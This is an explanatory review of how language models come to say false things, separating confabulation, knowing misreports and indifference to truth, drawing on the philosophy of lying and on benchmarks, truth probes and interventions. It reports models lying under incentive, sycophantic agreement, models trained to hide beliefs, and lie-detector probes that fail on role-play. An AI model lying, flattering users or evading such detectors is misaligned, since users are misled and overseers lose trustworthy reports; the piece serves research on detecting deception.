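# Ignorance, lying and indifference to truth as distinct computations in language models

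## Three ways a model can come to say something false

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a great deal of writing, from which it learns facts as well as grammar and style, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The resulting chatbots give false answers fairly often, usually in the same confident tone as true ones. Engineers and journalists tend to call all these answers "hallucinations", but the word covers several different events. The model may lack the fact, it may have the fact but output something else, or something other than the fact may determine the output, so that it makes no difference whether the model has the fact. Researchers can now examine part of the computation inside a model as it produces an answer, which lets them measure the differences between these events.

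The capital of Australia is Canberra, but a language model might say it is Sydney in several situations. A small model that has seen little text about Australia answers with the Australian city that appears most often in its training text. If asked again, it may well answer Melbourne. A larger model answers Canberra whenever it is asked plainly, but outputs Sydney when a developer has instructed it to get geography questions wrong. Without that instruction, the same large model agrees with a user who writes "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney, isn't it?" When a hotel chain asks it for cheerful copy about a new rooftop bar, it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, and the capital of Sydney is our roof."

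A reader who sees only the sentence can't tell these cases apart. They differ in how the output depends on what the model has stored about Australian cities: whether the model has information about the truth, whether that information influences the output, and in which direction.

Here, a model's *belief* is whatever it answers consistently when nothing pushes it towards a particular answer. This working definition makes no claim about consciousness, and finding out what a model believes in this sense takes separate tests. A *knowing misreport* is an assertion that contradicts the model's own belief. The small model's answer is instead a *confabulation*, a fluent, confident false answer given where the model lacks usable knowledge of the fact. A fact can be stored in a network without being usable, because the model fails to retrieve it for the question as worded.

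### What makes a false statement a lie

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, where, unknown to him, the comrade really is. Under the traditional definition, the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. Someone who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, has not lied even if there are none. The same applies to models. A model that represented Sydney as Australia's capital and was instructed to mislead might output "Canberra", and a fact-checker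 would mark the answer correct.

The fourth condition is the one philosophers dispute. A witness might testify falsely because the defendant's associates would otherwise kill him, without intending anyone in the courtroom to believe him. Many authors hold that he is still lying. Those who think lying requires an intention to deceive must either deny this or argue that he has some intention to deceive.

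This dispute matters for language models because an experimenter can study lying by instructing a model to lie. The experimenter, who is the only addressee, then knows that the answer will be false and cannot be deceived by it, so by the traditional definition the result looks more like acting than lying. Such cases are worth keeping because the part of lying that one can hope to find inside a network, holding one thing while outputting another, is fully present in them. For a model, then, a *lie* is a knowing misreport that comes from an instruction or a goal that the false statement serves. This definition leaves open whether the model also intends anybody to believe the statement.

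Philosophers also disagree about ignorance. Some think a speaker lies by asserting something they don't believe to be true, even if they don't believe it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Seana Shiffrin's view that agnostics who assert something without qualification "tell lies". On this view, someone who knows they have no idea what Australia's capital is, but flatly says "Sydney", is lying. The view has some merit for people, but applying it to models would group many confabulations with knowing misreports before anyone had checked whether the same processing produces them.

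### Speech without concern for truth

The hotel copy doesn't fit either description well. The model answers Canberra when asked, so ignorance does not explain the sentence. Nobody told it to write anything false, and the falsehood doesn't help promote the hotel. The line would work just as well for a hotel in Canberra with a rooftop bar.

The philosophical term for this kind of speech is bullshit. Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, located its essence in "indifference to how things really are". His clearest case is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The orator chooses his sentences to make the audience think he is a patriot, not to give them false beliefs about American history. A liar has to substitute a particular falsehood for the truth, so he must think he knows what the truth is. Frankfurt therefore considers lying, unlike bullshitting,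 a response to the truth.

Bullshit therefore need not be false. The orator may get the history right by luck, or because the true version happens to flatter him. Bullshit need not be careless either. Frankfurt counts advertising among the classic cases, and advertisers use pollsters and psychological testing to get every word as they want it. He also allows that the bullshitter attends to facts that affect whether he gets away with what he says, so what he says can still depend on the truth because it has to be plausible. Complete independence from the truth is a limiting case, and the definition for models describes that case. *Indifference to truth* means producing an assertion that would be the same whatever the model believed, with the belief playing no part in producing it.

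Frankfurt says that the bullshitter is unconcerned with truth and also misrepresents what he is up to. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, separated these two elements in order to apply the idea to ChatGPT. They define bullshit in general as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. *Hard* bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, while *soft* bullshit does not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design directs them at producing convincing text, and accuracy is a by-product. They argue more cautiously that ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit. That claim depends on treating the system's function, which is to pass for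 an ordinary conversational partner, as an intention of its own.

One common reply is that a model cannot be indifferent to truth because it is not the kind of thing that can care. A rock does not care about truth either, but we do not call it a bullshitter. Fisher (2024) gives two reasons for this reply. First, indifference may itself be a mental state, which a mindless machine cannot have. Second, even if indifference is only the absence of an attitude, a bullshitter has to say things, which on the usual view requires intentions. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. In *Output first*, a talk on this debate, Wyatt reports a related point from the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan, that a human bullshitter could care about the truth but does not, whereas it is contentious whether a model could care at all.

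Fisher sets aside attitudes and looks at the process that produces an answer. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as making claims in response to a request for facts without having assessed whether they are true. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an incident she had never heard of, and it told a story about a garden party in the summer of 1992. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Fisher took this as a hint of what a checking step could do, but noted that other users could still get invented accounts. By her definition, a system that checks its output is not bullshitting, even if poor sources lead it to a false answer, just as people who voice a false belief are not bullshitting.

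This is an improvement because it replaces a dispute about minds with a question about mechanism. But Fisher answers that question rather quickly, by assuming that ordinary next-word prediction involves no assessment of truth, so that any check would have to come from an added component or an outside source. Researchers can test whether the network itself separates true statements from false ones while producing an answer, and there is now good evidence that some networks do.

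The Glasgow argument has another weakness, which Wyatt also takes from Gunkel and Coghlan. Under it, every output counts as bullshit, from an invented list of articles to a referee's report that finds real flaws in a manuscript. Gunkel and Coghlan conclude that one should judge the output and not the process. That may be good advice for someone reading a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't help with the Sydney sentence, where the output is the same in all four settings and only the process differs. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, goes further and argues that applying Frankfurt to ChatGPT at all leads to conclusions that are hard to believe and works against its own purposes.

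DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, tries to defend the charge of bullshit by applying it to the model's training instead of the model. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. According to DeVilling, raters like answers that are fluent, complete and confident, and mark down "I don't know". The reward doesn't measure truth itself. On this view, a process rewarded for seeming right produces bullshit even if it contains nobody who is indifferent to the truth, which DeVilling calls "bullshit without bullshitter".

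This argument answers the objection about concern well enough, but it does not fully explain what happens in a given model, and DeVilling offers no experiments that would. When raters can easily check an answer, such as the capital of Australia, the surest way to satisfy them is to be right. Training on a reward that is not defined in terms of truth can therefore still produce a network whose answers depend on what is true. This incentive is weaker when raters cannot or do not check. The argument thus gives a reason to expect more indifference on some questions than on others, but we have to examine the model to find out which ones.

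DeVilling's own example shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart from transcripts alone. In October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user objected that it had no real-time access, the model apologised and agreed. DeVilling attributes the first answer to the reward, but the model had no way of knowing the time, so the answer may be confabulation. The apology might show that the model had the information that it lacked a clock all along and did not use it. Or, since the user had just supplied that information, the apology might be another case of agreeing with the user.

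### Four relations between belief and claim

The definitions all relate what the model believes to what it claims, which can be recorded separately. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this relation as a correlation, across many statements, between the probability the model assigns to a statement being true and whether the model claims it is true. A correlation near +1 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs. Near −1, the model systematically claims the opposite of what it believes, and near 0, its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. The paper proposes an index of indifference based on this last case.

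| Relation | If the belief were different | Correlation over many statements | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settled belief | There is nothing stable to change | No stable belief to correlate with | Confabulation |
| Claim follows belief | The claim changes with it | Near +1 | Honest error |
| Claim opposes belief | The claim changes, away from the new belief | Near −1 | Lie |
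| Claim independent of belief | The claim stays as it is | Near 0 | Indifferent sales copy |

The second column defines the three ways, and the third gives only evidence that a definition is met. A correlation cannot be measured from a single false sentence, and a contradiction between claim and belief is not enough to show which row the sentence belongs in. Both the ordered lie and the hotel copy contradict what the model answers when asked plainly. The belief helps to select the output in the lie, since the model has to avoid Canberra in order to obey, whereas the copy contradicts the belief only by coincidence.

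*Honest error* is easily confused with the other ways a model can say something false. Many people think Sydney is Australia's capital, and a model that has absorbed the mistake from their writing may answer "Sydney" every time, with high probability, however the question is worded. The model then has a false belief, and its answer faithfully expresses that belief, so a perfect lie detector would correctly not flag it. Liang and colleagues make much the same distinction between honest-mistake hallucinations, which follow an inaccurate belief, and hallucinations that disregard the model's beliefs.

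The border between honest error and confabulation is less sharp than it looks in the table. Both produce a false answer in a confident voice, but they differ in whether the model has a stable belief behind the answer. A model that answers Sydney 99 times out of 100 when asked for Australia's capital has a stable belief, while one that answers Sydney 40 times and spreads the rest over Melbourne, Perth and Canberra does not. Researchers have to choose a cutoff somewhere between these cases, and the choice is partly a convention. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A model in honest error needs a correction, while a confabulating model could also improve by learning to say that it does not know.

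*Sycophancy*, agreeing with a user's stated view because the user holds it, has no row of its own. It can arise in several ways, so Liang and colleagues prejudge the cause when they class it as a form of bullshit. The model that agreed about Sydney may have believed throughout that the capital was Canberra and said otherwise to please the user, which would be a knowing misreport. It may have had no settled belief and reasonably taken the user's word as evidence. The user's confidence may have changed the model's belief, so that it would answer Sydney even to a neutral question for the rest of the conversation. In that case, the claim matches the belief. Or the model may agree with whatever users say about capitals, regardless of what it believes.

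The correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims cannot by itself show why the model says something false. Suppose a model knows all the relevant facts and always agrees with the user. If it is tested only with users who are wrong about every statement, its claims will always contradict its beliefs, and the correlation will be −1. If the users are always right, the correlation will be +1, and with an equal mix of the two groups it will be 0. The same habit would look like lying, sincerity or indifference depending on which users the experimenter recruited. Researchers therefore have to show case by case whether sycophancy is also a knowing misreport, and being able to examine the model's processing helps a great deal.

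### Reading a network and changing it

Current chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, several dozen in many models. Each layer computes a new list for every token from the output of the layer below. These lists are the model's *activations*. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token.

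Within the layers, *attention heads* move information between positions in the text. When a model continues "The capital of Australia is", attention heads carry information it computed at "Australia" to the last word, where it predicts what comes next. A model has hundreds to thousands of heads, so researchers can study whether, for example, lying and confabulating use the same ones.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To train one for truth, a researcher runs the model on many statements known to be true or false and saves the activation at the last token of each, at a chosen layer. A simple probe computes a score *w · h + b*, where *h* is the activation, and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until true statements score high and false ones low. If the probe also works on statements outside its training data, the activations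 contain a *truth signal*, a pattern that differs between statements the model treats as true and those it treats as false. A *recognition signal* instead marks whether the model has stored information about the person or thing in question, so it could be strong for Australia in a model that has not stored the name of the country's capital.

The usual measure of a probe's success is *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about classes of animals, using Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. All four reached 1.0 on statements held back for testing. When the researchers repeated this with the model's weights set at random, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the signal came from the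 model's training rather than from the probes.

A probe with an excellent score on one type of sentence may be detecting something narrower than truth. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on all six in the newer and larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. The model's later layers may not use the pattern the probe finds, and if they don't, changing that pattern won't change what the model says.

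Researchers use an *intervention* to test whether a signal affects the output. They change activations during a run, by adding a pattern, removing it or swapping in activations from another run, and see whether the output changes. If removing the truth signal turns "Canberra" into a random city, the plain answer depended on that signal. A null result is harder to interpret, because the change may have been too small or the model may hold the same information in a second place. It is easier to interpret when the same intervention is known to work in another case. If changing the truth signal reliably altered the large model's plain answer about Australia but not the hotel's sentence, that would be decent evidence that the model carries the fact while it writes the copy, and that the copy does not depend on it.

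## How to establish what a model knows

To find out what happens inside a model when it lies, a researcher first has to collect lies, along with confabulations and honest errors to compare them with. If the model didn't know the fact in a third of the supposed lies, a probe trained on this collection will pick up a mixture of lying and ignorance. The probe may still get a high AUROC, because the test examples are mislabeled in the same way.

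Researchers can't tell from a false sentence alone whether a model was ignorant, lying or indifferent to the truth, so they also need evidence of what the model believed. The simplest evidence is the model's answer to the same question when nothing gives it a reason to answer incorrectly.

### Asking with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 test cases on this idea. Each case has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, a prompt that gives the model an incentive to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. The procedure has three steps:

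1. The model responds to the pressure prompt. A second language model, acting as a judge, records which version of the proposition the response asserts, if any.
2. The model answers the neutral question three times. For yes/no propositions it also answers two indirect questions about related details.
3. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a program compares them with the pressured statement. A conflict between the two counts as a lie.

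A case is labelled "no belief" when the model's answers to neutral prompts disagree or when the model doesn't know the answer. It is labelled an evasion when the response under pressure takes no position, and neither label counts as a lie.

Ren and colleagues use the true answer only for a separate accuracy score, not in this comparison, so a model that holds a false belief and repeats it under pressure counts as honest but inaccurate. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

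The second correlation needs some care because cases without a belief can't be lies but still count toward the total. Smaller models passed the consistency checks less often, so they can look honest partly because they have fewer beliefs to contradict. Ren and colleagues also calculate lying rates without the cases that lack a belief, which is a fairer way to compare models of different sizes.

Ren and colleagues checked their automatic labels against 150 examples they had labelled by hand, and the two agreed in 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up that removed the pressure, whether it had just lied, and its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. An error rate of around one in seven is tolerable for ranking models, but it is a handicap for training a probe on the labelled cases.

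A lie in this benchmark is a knowing misreport in the broad sense. The scenarios include an intent to mislead, but nobody measures that intent in the model. The hotel copy about Sydney would count as a lie, although the model's belief about Canberra may not have influenced it.

A model that guesses at random can also appear to hold a belief. On a yes/no proposition, random answers to three questions all agree a quarter of the time, but answers to five all agree only about 6% of the time, so the two indirect questions help rule out guessing.

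### Asking again in other words

To study ignorance, researchers need cases in which the model has no stable belief, which are of no use for studying lies. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) collected the model's most probable answer to each trivia question and five more generated with some randomness. If all six contained the correct answer, they counted the model as knowing the fact. If none did, they attributed the error to ignorance. They left out questions where only some of the six were correct.

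They then looked for errors on the questions each model knew, using four altered prompts. The mildest contained only a request for factual and precise answers, and the harshest put three other questions with wrong answers before the real question. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they knew. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had correctly named a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but answered "pentagon" under the mildest prompt.

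Nobody had asked the model for a falsehood there, and a false answer served no purpose. A model can therefore know a fact and still get it wrong without lying, and some of the contradictions that Ren and colleagues count may be such slips. A control prompt that is just as long and odd, but gives no incentive to lie, would show how many of them are.

The two kinds of error also respond differently to prompting. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but only 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance.

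Their test of knowledge keeps the wording of the question fixed, so a fact that the model could retrieve under another wording counts as missing. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, vary the wording. They put the question again in paraphrases that add no hints, with different instructions and different settings for randomness. If the original answer was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

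- *Semantic illusion*: at least one of the variants produces the correct answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no variant produces the correct answer, but at least one response admits doubt.
- *Confabulation*: every response is wrong and confident.

The first of these names comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

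Kim and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases per question and tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30 (Cohen's kappa was about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On average, the paraphrases made the correct answer no more probable than the original wording did, so they did not leak the answer.

The confabulation rate depends heavily on whether the instructions invite the model to say "I don't know". When they only asked for an answer, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. Adding the invitation cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressions of uncertainty to 32%.

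Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on uncertainty estimates gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that already expressed doubt. When the models had permission to answer "I don't know", these seven methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. Without that permission, the methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Among the uncertainty methods, those that read the model's internal states were best at detecting confabulation, and those that rely on the model's stated confidence were worst.

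The confabulation rate is only an upper bound on missing knowledge. When a model has failed on thirty wordings of a question, a thirty-first might still produce the correct answer, which would turn the confabulation into a semantic illusion. Trying more paraphrases can therefore only lower the rate or leave it unchanged.

That argument treats one correct answer as proof of knowledge, which is a lenient standard. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%. A model that picks at random from Australia's ten largest cities, which include Canberra, has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of naming Canberra at least once in ten independent tries. On a yes/no question, random guessing has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. The rule makes sense for open-ended trivia, where lucky guesses are rare, but under it almost no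 answer to a yes/no question would count as a confabulation.

### One question, ten paraphrases and a push

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia, then asks again in ten paraphrases. The researcher also uses a pressured prompt, which casts the model as an assistant for a Sydney travel agency that sells more tours when visitors think they are seeing the capital. In this prompt, a visitor asks which city is the capital. The first city listed in the table is the model's answer to the original question. Kim and colleagues' labels describe only the neutral answers, meaning those to the original question and its paraphrases.

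| Eleven neutral answers | Under pressure | Kim and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Label earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 11 | Canberra | Correct | Honest | Honest and correct |
| Canberra 11 | Sydney | Correct | Lie | Knowing misreport |
| Canberra 11 | "Australia has many fine cities" | Correct | Evasion | Evasion |
| Sydney 11 | Sydney | Confabulation | Honest, inaccurate | Honest error |
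| Sydney 11 | Canberra | Confabulation | Lie | Knowing misreport that is true |
| Sydney 5, Melbourne 4, Perth 2 | Sydney | Confabulation | No belief | Confabulation |
| Sydney 7, Canberra 4 | Sydney | Semantic illusion | No belief | Error with partial access to the fact |
| Sydney 6, "I'm not sure" 5 | Sydney | Expressed uncertainty | No belief | Confabulation under pressure |

The fourth row shows a gap in re-elicitation. The model in that row is in honest error, while the model in the sixth row is guessing. Kim and colleagues give both cases the same label, and Simhi and colleagues would attribute both to ignorance, because both groups check only whether answers are correct. Also checking whether the wrong answers agree with each other separates the two cases and requires nothing extra.

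The second row supports the label "knowing misreport" but not "lie", because the model may have answered Sydney either because of the travel agency's incentive or because the prompt mentioned Sydney so often. A better comparison would keep the agency and the visitor and remove only the sentence about selling tours. If the model then answers Canberra, the incentive caused the wrong answer.

### Evidence from the context, the training and the activations

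Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, build that smaller change into their definition of belief. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes a statement:

- **Context.** The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool the model has just used.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The model asserts the statement once the researcher makes the smallest change to the prompt that removes the pressure against it.
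- **Training.** The model does well on training text that it could predict only by taking the statement to be true.

Falsehoods that contradict the context are practical to study because anyone can label them from the transcript, and the labels carry over to any competent model. This let Hollinsworth and colleagues assemble a very large training set for their probes. But this labeling doesn't include questioning the model to check whether it knew the truth. If the model overlooked a tool result far back in a long transcript, its false report would be a mistake but would be labeled a knowing falsehood.

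Researchers often study lying in models that they have deliberately trained to hide something, but this training is weaker evidence than it seems that a model knows the truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to give that answer automatically.

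Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models and looked for each model's hidden belief in its written reasoning and in unrelated tasks. One model had learned that its user was female and that it should deny knowing this. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used the feminine form "allée". This is good evidence of the belief, because it affected something other than the denial. But they point out that the method is circular. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so the test set includes only lies that researchers can detect somewhere.

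A probe seems to offer a way round this, because it doesn't depend on what the model says. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with answers in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. They sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

- *Confabulation*: the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
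- *Deception*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept the word for consistency with earlier work and did not claim any intent.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK, a dataset of true and false factual claims, produced many cases of "deception". On that dataset, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought a better one would probably change the CREAK results. A badly worded prompt could therefore account for much of the apparent deception.

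The method's deeper problem is that a probe's output may not be what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person can forecast prices very well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys stocks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore require that the model use a representation for it to count as belief-like, in addition to requiring accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model used the information, so their "deception" cases show only that it was available.

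### Whether the belief survives the change of prompt

All the methods that rely on asking the model assume that it still believes under pressure what it said without pressure. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that any prompt can reveal what a model "really thinks", because a neutral prompt is one more context for the model to respond to. They don't conclude that models lack beliefs. Just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies, a system trained only to predict text may need to track the truth to predict it well. They consider it largely an empirical question whether a given model does so.

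*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes cases where the assumption looks doubtful. In one scenario from Ren and colleagues' benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its stiff posture, then assured the President that all was secure. It seems to have treated the prompt as fiction, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a false assertion.

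Smith and colleagues' other main case is the opposite. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, which counts against the idea that it was merely following instructions. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest error, and a researcher who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly call it a lie. Researchers can't avoid this problem by looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, because whether a falsehood is known also depends on what the model believes at the time.

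*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) fixes the reference point by definition. It compares every statement with the model's *default belief*, which is what the ordinary assistant says consistently in five neutral samples. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, whatever the character believes. The paper defends this choice on safety grounds, because the user reads the same falsehood either way. The definition gives clear labels, but it can't show whether the default belief still affects the model's computation while it plays the character.

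*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether models believe the claims they make in character. The researchers had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used a probe to score false claims that the figure would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on these scores. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per figure raised the scores by only 0.05. When the researchers inserted such claims as the model's own statements and then challenged them, the trained model stood by only 14%.

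Other kinds of training raised the scores more. A more thorough method of training a character raised them by 0.12 in the same model, which then defended 62% of the claims. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model behave badly across many subjects, caused the largest shift. It raised the scores of claims such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28.

These results support the assumption for well-known facts and prompted roles, with two reservations. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the scored statements in the user's turn, so they did not test the probe on claims the model was making itself. The roles also had some effect on the scores, because for all 15 historical characters the model was prompted to play, falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than similar ones the character would have rejected.

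Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing probes on claims that models had made in character, and many failed to flag the false ones. Their further tests suggest that the fault lay in the probes rather than in a change in the models' beliefs, since many of the probes tracked things like obedience to instructions or how probable a response was. A simple probe trained on better-chosen examples separated true answers from false ones even when the model was in character. The model therefore still held information about the truth, at least for facts as familiar as the shape of the Earth. Gemini's belief about its own name is different, because the prompt is one of the few places where a model can learn what it is called.

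## Answering when the model does not know

A model that has stored the capital of Australia still has to retrieve it when a user asks. Researchers have traced retrieval most closely in short completions such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where the next word has to state a particular fact. The way a network retrieves a fact it has stored is a baseline for studying how it answers without one.

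### How a model recalls a fact

Mor Geva and colleagues described recall in 2023 as three steps, which run from the lower layers of the network to the upper ones:

1. In the early layers, the activations at "Barack Obama" take on information about him, such as the places where he lived and studied.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry this information to the last word of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute the prompt asks for and gives "Honolulu" a high probability.

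Recall can fail at the start, because the model has stored almost nothing about the person, or near the end, because it has stored plenty but extracts the wrong attribute. Either way, the model still names a city in a fluent sentence.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a way to separate these failures. They built 12,293 prompts from facts in the Wikidata database and tested two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on them. For each wrong answer, they blocked later positions in the text from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed.

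A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because it is a plausible city. Blocking her name then has little effect on the output. A model that answers "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace is using an association from its training text, where the two names often occur together. Blocking his name therefore changes the output a lot.

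Cheang and colleagues called an error an *associated hallucination* if the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise. This cutoff is fairly strict. Some correct answers also fall below it, so some unassociated hallucinations probably draw on the subject as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

| LLaMA-3-8B | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
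|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of answers about the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC against correct answers, probes on internal states | – | 0.58–0.69 | 0.91–0.93 |
| AUROC against correct answers, answer probability or subject popularity | – | 0.48–0.49 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Refusals after tuning on errors of the same kind | – | 33% | 82% |

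Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the labeling selects errors that depend on the subject. Cheang and colleagues therefore also disrupted activations that the labeling had not used, at the subject's name and at the last word. Disrupting either one affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, and unassociated errors much less. So the model produces the "Chicago" answer by much the same process as a correct answer.

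This explains the detection results. The probes detect whether the model recalled something about the subject, but they are poor at detecting whether it recalled the right thing. An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance but far too low to rely on. Mistral showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of at most 0.63 for associated errors and at least 0.81 for unassociated ones.

The table also shows that associated errors, the hard-to-detect kind, make up 16% of all LLaMA's errors but 29% of its errors about the most popular subjects (14 out of 48). Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. If users mostly ask about well-known people and places, associated errors will make up more than 16% of the errors they meet.

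All of this is consistent with the near-perfect truth probes described earlier, since those track what the *model* treats as true. "Chicago" may be an honest error, which such a probe should mark as true, or the model may have stored Honolulu and retrieved the wrong city this once. Cheang and colleagues took one answer per prompt, so their labels can't separate these cases, but asking the question again in different words could. Unassociated errors fit the definition of confabulation much better, because the model's probabilities were spread over many possible answers, whereas for associated errors they were concentrated on a few.

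Developers often try to reduce false answers by training a model to decline. Cheang and colleagues tested this by tuning LLaMA on 1,000 prompts it had answered wrongly, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 it had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new prompts of that kind. But it refused prompts that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). Even after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of the prompts that led to them.

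These experiments cover one-word completions by two fairly small models. Cheang and colleagues did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering, which could account for the fact that Obama's time in Chicago came later.

### Recognizing a name

If the network's activity is different when the model has no information about Brenda Johnston, that difference could in principle trigger a refusal to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models that does something like this.

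Ferrando and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are called *features*, and many of them respond to something a person can name. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the rest.

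For each of the four entity types, they computed how often each feature was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. They then picked the feature whose lowest score across the types was highest, so that a feature specific to one type, such as famous athletes, would not be chosen. The reverse calculation gave a feature for unknown entities. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

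The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

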